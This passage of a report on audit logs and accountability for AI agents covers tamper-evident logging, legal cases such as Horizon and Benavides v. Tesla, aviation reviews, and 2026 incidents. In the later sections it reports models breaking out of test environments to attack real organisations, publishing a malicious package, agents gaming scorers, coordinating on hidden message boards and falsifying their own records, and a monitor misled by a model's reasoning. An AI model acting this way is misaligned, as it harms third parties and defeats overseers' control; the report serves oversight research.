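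The company should therefore send each new root to somebody who would not help it to cheat, such as its external auditor or a time-stamping service. The recipient learns nothing about the payments from the root. If the company sends a root every hour, an administrator can still rewrite entries made since the last one was sent, but not older entries. Sending roots also prevents backdating. If the auditor received a root at 11:00 and the employee's approval is not in the tree it was computed from, somebody added the approval later, even if the entry shows an earlier time.

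A dishonest company could keep two logs and show a different one to each auditor. Crosby and Wallach therefore require auditors to compare the root hashes they receive, or the company to publish them so that everyone sees the same ones. Their scheme assumes at least one honest auditor, and it detects tampering only if someone checks the log.

Certificate Transparency applies these ideas on a very large scale. Browsers rely on certificates to confirm that a website is genuine, so a fraudster who is wrongly issued a bank's certificate can impersonate the bank. Certificate Transparency puts certificates into public logs built as Merkle trees. The logs accept wrongly issued certificates as well as proper ones, but the bank can spot the false entries because it knows which certificates it requested.

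### Who should write the record

That limit applies to every method of this kind. Cryptography can show that an entry has not changed since it was written, but not that it was true when written. Crosby and Wallach acknowledge that a malicious participant could insert garbage. If the accounts agent could write to the log and entered "supplier confirmed new account by phone", the hash chain would preserve that sentence even if no call took place.

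For this reason, the system that monitors the agent should write the record, not the agent. The harness can copy the details directly from each tool call. The record should also include the agent's own explanation, labelled as the agent's statement.

Copilot's missing entries illustrate the risk of letting an assistant's behaviour affect its own log. The log named the file or omitted it depending on how the user had asked for the answer. Pistachio notes that, by design, a file Copilot reads for a user is logged as a Copilot interaction and not as an ordinary file access. There was therefore no ordinary entry to consult instead. If the file store had separately recorded every file it supplied, the wording of a request would have made no difference.

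Zhang's design follows the rule because it treats the agent as untrusted and has a separate program, the kernel, check each action and write the log. Sharif's draft is less clear, because entries are signed with the agent's own key, and a valid signature proves very little if the model can use that key. The draft defines an agent as the whole software system around the model, so a company could keep the key in that software, out of the model's reach.

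The log also has to be physically separate from the agent, or nearly so, because a coding agent that can run commands may be able to edit any file on its computer, including the harness's log. The harness should immediately send each entry to another machine where the agent has no login, using an account that can add entries but not change or delete them.

The harness can still make mistakes, such as recording a payment as sent when the bank rejected it. A second record from the bank would reveal this, and would also help detect tampering with the harness by somebody at the company.

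### What logging costs

Nian and colleagues tested Aegis, which signs and chains its records, and found a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for intercepting a call and checking it against policy. The slowest 1% of the 1,000 calls took more than 23.1 milliseconds. At the median, an agent that makes 50 tool calls would be delayed by about 0.4 seconds in total. Nian and colleagues do not report how much of the delay came from signing. Other results also suggest that speed is not a serious obstacle. Zhang reports a median of less than 1.3 milliseconds per action for PunkGo, and in 2009 Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core.

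Few systems have this protection, even though it adds little overhead. Nian and colleagues found tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records in only two of the approaches they surveyed.

Storage costs more than hashing, because a full action record includes everything the model received before each response. A run with 50 responses, each with 100,000 tokens of context (about 400 KB of text), would produce 20 MB of records. A company with 1,000 runs a day would produce 7.3 terabytes a year, and at €20 per terabyte per month it would pay about €146 a month to store a year's records. Most of each context repeats the previous one, so saving only the changes would reduce the total considerably, while including screen images and video would increase it. For most companies, the larger expense will be staff time to check the log and answer questions about it.

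### How long to keep records

A company should decide how long to keep records by considering how long problems take to surface, because the AI Act's six-month minimum is a poor guide to how long records remain useful. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false police tip in its own logs, and a supplier might not query a missing payment until it prepares its annual accounts. Logs deleted after 30 days would not have helped in either case.

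Keeping everything for ever causes problems too, because audit records contain a lot of personal data, such as suppliers' bank details and how long each employee spends on each invoice. The General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. It also lets people ask for their data to be erased, with exceptions that include data needed for legal obligations or legal claims. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that full audit records can conflict with these principles but do not resolve the conflict.

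The longer cockpit recordings raised similar worries. Thirty-seven commenters on the US proposal discussed privacy, and some feared that investigators would listen to earlier, unrelated flights. The FAA replied that its own rules prevent it from using the recordings to fine pilots or act against their licences. But it has no control over what airlines do with recordings they hold, so pilots have to negotiate similar protection with their employers.

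Erasure is particularly difficult in a tamper-evident log because deleting an entry looks the same as tampering. Sharif proposes storing hashes of inputs and outputs instead of the raw data, and replacing any deleted record with a "tombstone" so that the chain stays intact. The tombstone should also state who deleted the record, when and under what rule, because otherwise it could be used to hide evidence.

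An investigator can't work backwards from a hash to find out where the money went, so the company needs to store the content separately, with its own deletion date. Hashes can also reveal private data, because somebody with a list of suppliers' account numbers could hash each one and see which matched. To prevent this, the software can add a long random number to the content before hashing and store that number with the content. When the company deletes both, the hash in the log still fits the chain, but nobody can use it to test guesses.

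Crosby and Wallach describe how to delete old entries and prove that nothing else was deleted. They attach labels to the branches of the Merkle tree as well as to the entries. For example, each branch could carry the latest deletion date of any entry beneath it. Once that date has passed, the company can remove the whole branch and keep only its hash and label, and an auditor can confirm that everything in it was due for deletion. If the supplier's complaint arrives before then, the company can extend the deletion date for the payment's records, but it would need to log the change as a new entry because altering the original label would change the root.

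## Who is held responsible on the strength of the record?

Even a complete, unaltered log of the €48,000 payment might name only the employee who clicked, and not the people who designed the approval screen and set the 10:30 deadline. Better records could lead to fairer judgements or just make the employee easier to blame.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the human operator of an automated system can take the moral and legal blame when the whole system fails, despite having had little control over the technology. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology at the operator's expense.

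One of her examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no gauge that directly showed how much cooling water was left, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

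Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that blaming them leaves out the designers who omitted the gauge and the managers who had put up with a troublesome pipe for weeks.

The same case also suggests that a good information record can clear a person. The operators' decision to turn off the pumps looks incompetent on its own, but it is understandable given what their instruments displayed. Such a record doesn't always change public opinion, though. Elish quotes a journalist in a 1999 documentary who still maintained that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left it alone.

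An information record can also count against the operator, as the video and phone records did in Tempe, where only the operator faced charges. Fair treatment depends on whether the record covers the system and the organisation as thoroughly as it covers the person, and on who can access it.

### The Post Office and Horizon

From around 2000, branches of Britain's Post Office used Horizon, an accounting system run by the technology company Fujitsu. The Post Office expected the subpostmasters who managed the branches to cover any shortfall that Horizon reported. Between 1999 and 2015, prosecutors wrongly charged more than 900 of them with theft and false accounting, and the Post Office brought most of the cases itself.

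In *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019), the High Court considered whether Horizon could have caused the shortfalls, whether Fujitsu could change a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge, and whether the system logged such changes. According to a summary prepared for the Post Office board, the court found a "material risk" that bugs had caused shortfalls, and found that Fujitsu had wide powers to edit branch data remotely, under "inadequate" controls. The Post Office had denied for years that remote editing was possible, and conceded it only shortly before the trial.

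In the original version of Horizon, these edits could look like the branch's own entries, so investigators needed a log of what the engineers did. Fujitsu did not log the use of its most powerful accounts until 2009, and until July 2015 the log recorded when an engineer signed in and out but not what the engineer changed. For a shortfall in 2012, the log might show that an engineer had been signed in that day, but not whether they had changed the branch's accounts. Courts should have found the cause of many of these shortfalls impossible to determine, but they convicted people of theft.

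Fujitsu also kept a protected archive of each branch's transactions, which was much better evidence than the summaries the Post Office usually relied on. Subpostmasters could not search it. The Post Office had to request extracts from Fujitsu, which charged for requests beyond a yearly allowance, and in many prosecutions the Post Office never obtained them. Computer Weekly reported that Alan Bates, the subpostmaster who later led the group's lawsuit, had asked for access to check the data in the system. When he asked the Post Office what to do about a shortfall of about £1,000, it did not respond.

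Horizon also produced approvals that meant very little. Subpostmasters had to balance their accounts every four or five weeks before starting a new trading period. Bates carried his discrepancies forward because he feared that resetting them to zero would mean accepting Horizon's figures. His caution proved justified in 2007, when the High Court ruled that another subpostmaster, Lee Castleton, had to disprove his accounts because he had signed them. The Post Office had sued him over a shortfall of about £25,000, although he had repeatedly phoned the helpline about the discrepancies. He lost, and legal costs of £321,000 bankrupted him.

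The law of evidence made this worse. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. After Parliament repealed that rule, courts presumed that a computer was working unless there was evidence to the contrary. Subpostmasters needed evidence of faults to challenge the presumption, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence.

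According to *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2021), the commission that investigates possible miscarriages of justice referred the cases for appeal partly because the prosecutions had depended on Horizon's reliability. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in that judgment, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by law in 2024.

The Ministry of Justice consulted on changing the presumption between January and April 2025. It suggested exempting routine material such as text messages, digital photographs and breathalyser readings from the change. Some limit is sensible, because few prosecutions could proceed if every phone needed an expert witness. *Recommendations for the Probity of Computer Evidence* (Marshall, Christie and colleagues, 2021) had proposed that anyone relying on a computer record should first disclose the system's known faults and the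 records of how its operators control access and changes. In the Horizon cases, this disclosure would have revealed the gaps in Fujitsu's log before anyone went to prison.

If an AI agent used an employee's login and only the company could search the full trace, the employee would be in much the same position as a subpostmaster.

### Benavides v. Tesla

In a case about a Tesla crash, the plaintiffs eventually got the data only by extracting it themselves. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, the car's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (Insurance Journal (2026)). It hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

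The car's computer compiled a "snapshot" of what its systems had detected and done, and sent it to Tesla. Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, report that Tesla's system confirmed receipt and the car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally did. The plaintiffs requested the crash data in May 2023. Tesla searched its servers, did not find the snapshot, and told them the car had never sent it.

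The Florida Highway Patrol still had the car's computers. In October 2024 a hacker working with the plaintiffs opened a copy of the data and within minutes found the snapshot, along with proof that Tesla had received it.

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of a cover-up and asked the judge to rule against the company without a trial on the central issue. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida refused in its *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025). The judge was not persuaded that Tesla had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy evidence, but found a "negligent failure" to produce data that Tesla had held from the start, and ordered the company to pay the plaintiffs' related costs. Thadani and Siddiqui also report a Tesla engineer's testimony that somebody at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy of the data in its central database.

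According to the video the hacker made from the snapshot, the car detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian about 116 feet ahead. At 62 mph, those distances are roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds from impact. Both sides used the video at trial. Tesla's lawyer argued that it showed McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the car had failed to warn him that the road was ending.

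An older record could also count against either the driver or the system. When a driver ignored its warnings to pay attention, Autopilot gave a "strikeout" and switched off until the driver had put the car into park and back into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months, including one on the day of the crash, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment*. This is strong evidence that he was a careless driver, but also evidence that the system had repeatedly detected his carelessness and kept letting him turn Autopilot back on.

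In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs, and 33% on Tesla. It awarded $243 million against the company, including $200 million in punitive damages. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), the plaintiffs mainly criticised Autopilot's design for letting drivers use it on roads it was not designed for and for doing too little to keep them attentive.

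It is hard to tell how much the snapshot itself affected the split, because the jury also heard a great deal about the missing data. In its request for a new trial, Tesla (2025) complained that three witnesses had testified about nothing else. The judge had ruled that Tesla's handling of the data was irrelevant to punitive damages, but still let the plaintiffs argue that it showed Tesla knew its system was defective. One of the plaintiffs' experts told the press she thought the jury awarded the punitive damages because of a cover-up. If she is right, Tesla's poor handling of the record may have cost it more than the record's contents did.

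The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla has appealed. In July 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) and a business coalition each filed a brief supporting Tesla. The coalition's brief argues against any duty to fit non-standard safety features (U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026)).

Crash data can also help a manufacturer. After a Model 3 hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, the NTSB found that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot (Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). But families should not have to rely on a hacker to find out whether the data supports their case or the manufacturer's. The hacker who helped in Florida says Tesla has since tightened access so much that he couldn't extract crash data today.

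### Mock jurors and a radiologist who disagreed with AI

A record that a person overruled an AI system can be especially damaging to that person if the system was right. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein, Brian Sheppard and colleagues asked 1,334 US adults to act as jurors. Each read about a radiologist whose patient was suing over a missed brain bleed or a missed lung cancer. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about AI. The table gives the share who thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care.

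| What the participants learned | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI also missed the problem | 50% | 64% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34% | 56% |
| The AI found the problem | 73% | 79% |
| The AI found it, and half of its alarms are false | 49% | 73% |

In both the brain bleed and lung cancer cases, participants judged the radiologist more harshly when the AI had found the problem, though the radiologist's mistake was the same either way. Learning that half of the AI's alarms were false removed this effect for the brain bleed. For lung cancer it made a smaller difference, which could be due to chance.

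These were short written cases, without lawyers, expert witnesses or discussion among jurors, so the percentages would probably differ in a real trial. The direction of the effect is still worrying, because it gives radiologists a reason to go along with the AI. If half of its alarms are false, a radiologist who accepts all of them will order one unnecessary follow-up for every real problem. Patients rarely sue over an unnecessary scan, so accepting every alarm is legally safer for the radiologist even if it leaves patients worse off.

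Hospitals also have a reason not to keep the AI's output. For the brain bleed, a record that the AI had found the problem raised the share siding against the radiologist by 17 percentage points compared with no AI. A record that the AI had also missed it lowered the share by only six points, which could be chance. A hospital that considered only lawsuits would therefore prefer no record. Deleting output after a complaint would be reckless, since a court may penalise the hospital and a jury may suspect a cover-up, but the hospital could decide never to store the output.

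It is better to store more, starting with the AI's error rate at the time. The radiologist could also briefly note why they disagreed with the AI, although the experiment did not test whether jurors would give these notes any weight. The accounts department also needs to record the error rate of its warnings. An employee who dismissed a notice that a supplier's account had changed will look negligent after a fraud, unless the record also shows that 99 of the last 100 such notices were false alarms.

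### Access for the people affected

A patient or a supplier usually can't see any of these records. Shi and DiFranzo point out that an operator may have a complete trace of an agent's action while the person it affected has no notice that it happened, no identifier to quote and no way to get it corrected. In their example, a booking agent cancels another passenger's travel. That passenger may need only a description of the action that involved them, the authority the agent claimed, the name of the responsible organisation and a way to get the mistake corrected. They do not need the full trace, which might expose other people's data.

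European law gives people some rights to an explanation. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an Austrian woman, refused a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit check, was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had actually used her data. A mathematical formula would not be enough. If the company claims trade secrets, it must show them to a court or regulator, which decides what she may see. Article 86 of the AI Act will add a right to an explanation of the AI's role in many high-risk decisions. Neither right extends to the logs, so a person who suspects that the explanation is wrong still has to persuade someone with more power to check it.

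### Workers who object to being recorded

People who use AI at work complain, by contrast, that the record contains too much about them. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 practitioners about keeping records to make AI accountable. It found evidence that employees resist such record-keeping and warns of surveillance and risks to privacy. Resistance can also make the record incomplete, because staff may discuss their doubts about a payment in person and log only the approval.

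The objection is about fairness as well as privacy. A typical log would record the time of the employee's click to the second but omit the manager's decision to give one person 60 payments to approve by 10:30. The company could log changes to deadlines, staffing and screen designs in the same trail, with the names of the people who made them. It could also let employees see and copy their own records, so that someone accused of carelessness could prove what the screen had displayed. Constant recording would still be unpleasant, but employees would get some benefit from it. Limits on using the records for discipline matter too, and aviation has the most experience with those.

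### Naming who could have overruled the decision

Rosenbacke and colleagues want every organisation that acts on the output of advanced AI to record who acted on it, who could have overruled it and what happened. For AI developers' decisions, the record would also cover who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision beforehand and whether anyone could still stop or reverse it. The record would name anyone who overrides a warning.

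The proposal's stated aim is to stop committees from obscuring who made a decision, not to make one person answer for an institution's failure. Reviewers would judge a decision by what people knew at the time, so that a reasonable decision with a bad outcome "is defended by its record". Someone who ignored a warning without giving a written reason would have no such defence. The radiology experiment suggests that reviewers will find it hard to judge decisions only by what people knew at the time.

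The record could also create a new crumple zone. On paper, the accounts employee could have overruled the agent, but they had only a few seconds for each payment and no sign that the account had changed. Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as requiring authority, information and time, so the record should show whether the named person had all three. For the €48,000 payment, it should name the employee who could have refused it, the manager who could have moved the deadline, and whoever could have put the new account number on the screen.

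## How are records reviewed after something goes wrong?

If the supplier complains about the missing €48,000, somebody has to read the records, question the employee and decide what to change. How much they find out depends partly on who they are and what they are allowed to do with the answers. Aviation has arranged such reviews for decades, while AI companies were still working out how to do it in summer 2026.

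### How aviation learns from mistakes

The NTSB investigates airliner accidents in the United States. The board is separate from the FAA, which writes and enforces the rules, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the airline. It can subpoena records, and it decides what to examine and publish. The airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union can take part because the board needs their technical knowledge. But they may not send lawyers, and the board writes the conclusions.

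An aviation accident investigation is meant to prevent another accident, and under ICAO's rules it should not apportion blame or liability. In US lawsuits for damages, lawyers cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions, but they can use the facts its investigators gather.

Airlines also review flights on which nothing went wrong. Software searches the data from quick access recorders for events such as a fast descent close to the ground. One such event may be a pilot's mistake, but 50 at the same runway suggest a badly designed approach. At many airlines, only a gatekeeper, often from the pilots' union, can identify the pilot, whom they may phone to ask what happened. Under US rules for approved programmes, the FAA does not use this data to penalise pilots or airlines, except for crimes and deliberate acts.

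Flight data can't show why a pilot misread a chart, so aviation also collects confidential reports. The US system grew out of a near miss in autumn 1974, when a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and almost hit a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system passed the warning to other airlines. Six weeks later the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

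The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA's analysts may phone the reporter with questions, and they remove identifying details before adding a report to a public database. The FAA normally waives the penalty for a violation it learns of from another source if the violation was inadvertent and the person reported it to ASRS within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Because reporting is voluntary, the database shows what kinds of mistakes people make but not how often they make them.

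The ASRS is an example of just culture, and a similar policy in Denmark led to far more reporting. Denmark passed a law in 2001 protecting aviation staff who reported their mistakes, and its air traffic control company received 980 reports in the following year, compared with 15 the year before. The increase was presumably due to greater candour rather than more dangerous flying.

Deciding which mistakes are honest is difficult. EU aviation law protects conduct that fits a person's training and experience, but not gross negligence or wilful violations. An employee who approved a payment because the screen didn't show the new account made an honest mistake, while one who shared their login with a colleague to clear the queue broke a rule deliberately. Dismissing a clear warning could be either, depending on how many earlier warnings had been false.

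These protections can frustrate people who want somebody to answer for the harm. A company could run two inquiries, one to improve the process and one to consider discipline. Investigators in both would use the logs, but only those in the first would see what the employee said in confidence.

### Blameless reviews in software

Software companies borrowed some of these ideas for their postmortems, the written reviews that follow a failure. John Allspaw of the online marketplace Etsy described the approach in *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture* (2012). Engineers give a detailed account of what they did, what they expected and what they assumed, without fear of punishment.

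On 31 January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, deleted the data on its main database while trying to repair a spare one. GitLab's public review did not name the engineer, and much of it was about why the company could not simply restore a backup. The regular backups had been failing because of a software mismatch, and a mail system had rejected the emails that should have warned staff. If the review had stopped at the engineer's mistake, GitLab might have gone on without working backups.

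Blameless reviews have much less basis in law than aviation investigations. The company usually chooses the reviewers, sets the scope and decides what to publish, and no special law keeps the results out of court. A company that doesn't blame its engineers should still have to answer to an outside body.

### Anthropic searches its own transcripts

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two days later Anthropic began looking for similar cases in its own records.

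According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company searched 141,006 evaluation runs and by the second day had found three incidents in which Claude broke into real organisations' systems. In each, Claude was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The earliest incident dated from April. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by publication had noticed the intrusion.

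The July search missed a set of runs with internet access. Staff found them in August while assembling transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, before METR had read anything. The runs contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September and explained that it had used an AI agent for the July search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to publish quickly.

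Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%. Claude reviewed those in the second stage and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or worse severity.

Finding all four again is encouraging, but it shows only that the scan could detect the kind of incident the company already knew about. Milder cases were still turning up weeks later, including the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

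### Why storing the transcripts was not enough

In the most serious of the four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and Claude used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

The run contained 1,881 numbered actions. The model reached the internet at about action 30 and settled on the PyPI plan between actions 60 and 69. At action 82 it reasoned that uploading to the real PyPI would be an attack and not acceptable, but then decided that the site was probably simulated. It did not publish the package until roughly action 1,400.

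Anyone reading the transcript as it was produced would therefore have had more than 1,300 actions in which to stop the attack. The transcript recorded the danger in plain English, but no person or program with the power to intervene was checking it. Storing a transcript only makes oversight possible, and in this case oversight began in late July, too late to prevent the attack but in time to help notify the victims and fix the test environment.

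Before then, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had monitored some high-risk evaluations, in a few cases in real time, but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the fact. The three incidents found in July involved six of 141,006 runs, so a random 10% sample would have had a 47% chance of including at least one of those runs, and a 1% sample about 6%.

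### A changed diagnosis

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as their developers intend. It based this judgment largely on the models' written reasoning. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic concluded that the model believed this. By September, the company had decided that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

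| Model | What it did | Anthropic's view in July | Anthropic's view in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target | Realised the company was real but carried on | Reckless, because it hardly ever questioned whether the company was a permitted target |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published the malicious package | Believed that it was in a simulation | Explained away strong evidence that the internet was real |
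| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped once it realised the target was real, which was a hopeful sign | May have stopped by luck |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third-party systems after failing to abort its task | Not yet found | No more severe than the others, on a first look |

Researchers got much of the new evidence by re-running the models from chosen points in the saved transcripts, after changing something the models had just read. If Mythos 5 had acted only because it thought the internet was fake, evidence that the internet was real should have made it stop.

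At action 67, as it was about to commit to the PyPI plan, the unaltered model wrote about 11% of the time that its target might be real. Added evidence that the site was real raised that figure to 88%, but the model still took actions outside its test environment about 45% of the time, roughly as often as before.

The model's behaviour changed when the researchers added a more direct statement that the server was on the public internet and was not a copy. It never continued with the upload by its original route, though in 22% of the re-runs it looked for a simulated way to do it. So the model did take account of whether the internet was real, but it seems to have carried on as long as the evidence left any room for doubt.

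In another test, the researchers showed each result from the original run to a fresh copy of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the original run, the model had clearly done so in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. Its earlier commitment to the plan had apparently affected how it interpreted later results.

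The re-runs also cast doubt on a hopeful finding from July, that the internal research model had stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. Anthropic had suggested that newer models might behave better. When researchers re-ran parts of the transcript, the model continued the attack in most cases.

These experiments have weaknesses. Edited transcripts do not perfectly reproduce the original environment, and a model that starts halfway through an attack may continue it partly because the earlier steps are already in its context. AI graders also classified most of the results. Comparisons between altered and unaltered transcripts are more reliable than any single percentage, and Anthropic relies mainly on those comparisons. The September account is better supported than the July one, but the experiments could not show what Mythos 5 "really" believed.

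### Changes and criticism

By the end of August, Anthropic had added a classifier that checks whether a model is probing its test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. If so, the classifier blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also moved high-risk tests to stronger isolation and asked outside testers to check before each evaluation that the environment is sealed. Prompts now have to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as descriptions that may be false.

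When Anthropic tested its monitors on the three main incidents, the new live blocking tools reliably caught the behaviour. A separate monitor, which reads the models' reasoning after a run, missed the Mythos 5 case because it relied on that reasoning and treated the environment as simulated, the same error Anthropic's staff made in July. Human and automated reviewers should therefore check what the agent did before reading its explanation.

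In August, Greg Casar, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, led a request for information about the incidents, and Anthropic replied on 24 August. In a letter of 2 September, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient. Anthropic had not released the logs, and it had not said whether anyone noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July or who was responsible for checking. He also argued that nothing in the reply suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents, since the review began only after OpenAI's disclosure.

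That last criticism is persuasive, because the affected organisations had not noticed either. Casar had also asked Anthropic to confirm whether there were only three incidents, and a week later the company disclosed the fourth. It also published the results of its re-runs and the Mythos 5 transcript at that time, which met part of his request. In July, Anthropic had said it could not yet release other transcripts because it needed to protect the victims. That is a fair reason to withhold them from the public, but not from an investigator who can keep them confidential.

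### Earlier warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's records contained warning signs long before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents could install software through an internal store called Artifactory, and in May some of them began leaving each other messages there. OpenAI says that around 26 May an internal team saw some of this activity, as well as instances of forbidden internet access.

On 27 June a security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory. OpenAI took it offline, made some repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day agents built a new message board, and between 11 and 13 July they broke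 into Hugging Face. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity again until 19 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) sums this up as a failure to act on several warnings. At least two decisions look like missed chances to intervene: letting the test continue on 27 June and resuming on 7 July. Hindsight bias makes them look more obvious now than they did then. But the responders in June already knew about the message board, while OpenAI says that its existence and significance were not apparent in early July to the leaders responsible for incident response. The people who needed the information did not have it, much as TWA's pilots did not know what United's pilots knew about the mountain.

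### Outside investigators at OpenAI

OpenAI let outsiders examine part of what happened. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe six days on the company's premises over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Two of them work for METR, and the third, who works for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was on contract to METR.

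They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and that about 700 of those agents took part in the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they were looking for a way to trick the automated scorer.

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search could easily have missed agents that used the board in other ways. After the investigators pointed out that the data were incomplete, OpenAI provided a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators checked its coverage by picking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They estimated that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, though many transcripts had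 parts missing and some agents had falsified entries in their own records.

No one could read all the records in six days, since a single transcript often ran to millions of tokens. The investigators used AI agents, with about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, to produce over a thousand pages of analysis. These agents made errors that the team did not catch for some time, and they tended to side with the agents they were studying. The team relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

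OpenAI also set important limits:

- **Period.** The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. It excluded the message boards in May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.
- **Questions.** The two sides agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour. OpenAI's safeguards, its response and its planned repairs were all out of scope.
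- **Publication.** OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators had to paraphrase others. They could describe the terms of the work and say whether redactions had removed anything important.

Critics objected that OpenAI had imposed restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation, and some called for access and editorial freedom like the NTSB's. The investigators took no payment apart from free use of the models, but Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They say this influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

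The report is still good evidence about the agents, because the team tested its data and described the data's weaknesses in unusual detail. But it cannot establish whether OpenAI's staff oversaw the agents properly. An accident investigation with the same limits would examine the aircraft but not the airline's maintenance or the pilots' training.

### Evaluators with longer access

The Decoder reports that, after the Hugging Face attack, METR urged AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations.

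METR's agreement with Anthropic, announced in September, goes further than its work at OpenAI. It covers all four incidents and runs for an initial eight weeks, which can be extended. METR can see transcripts from outside the incident period, and employees may share confidential information with its investigators. METR does not appear to have published the results by early December 2026.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a separate incident with Mythos 5 in its own tests. AISI (2026) published an analysis of the model's behaviour, and Anthropic analysed the incident independently. Two teams with different interests are less likely to make the same mistake, although each was examining an incident that involved its own organisation.

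Anthropic has also begun giving outsiders access before anything goes wrong. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff would have nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk-assessment team, along with company computers and office space. Anthropic has no veto over their published risk analysis, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

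This is a clear improvement on the earlier terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked publication, though it made no redactions.

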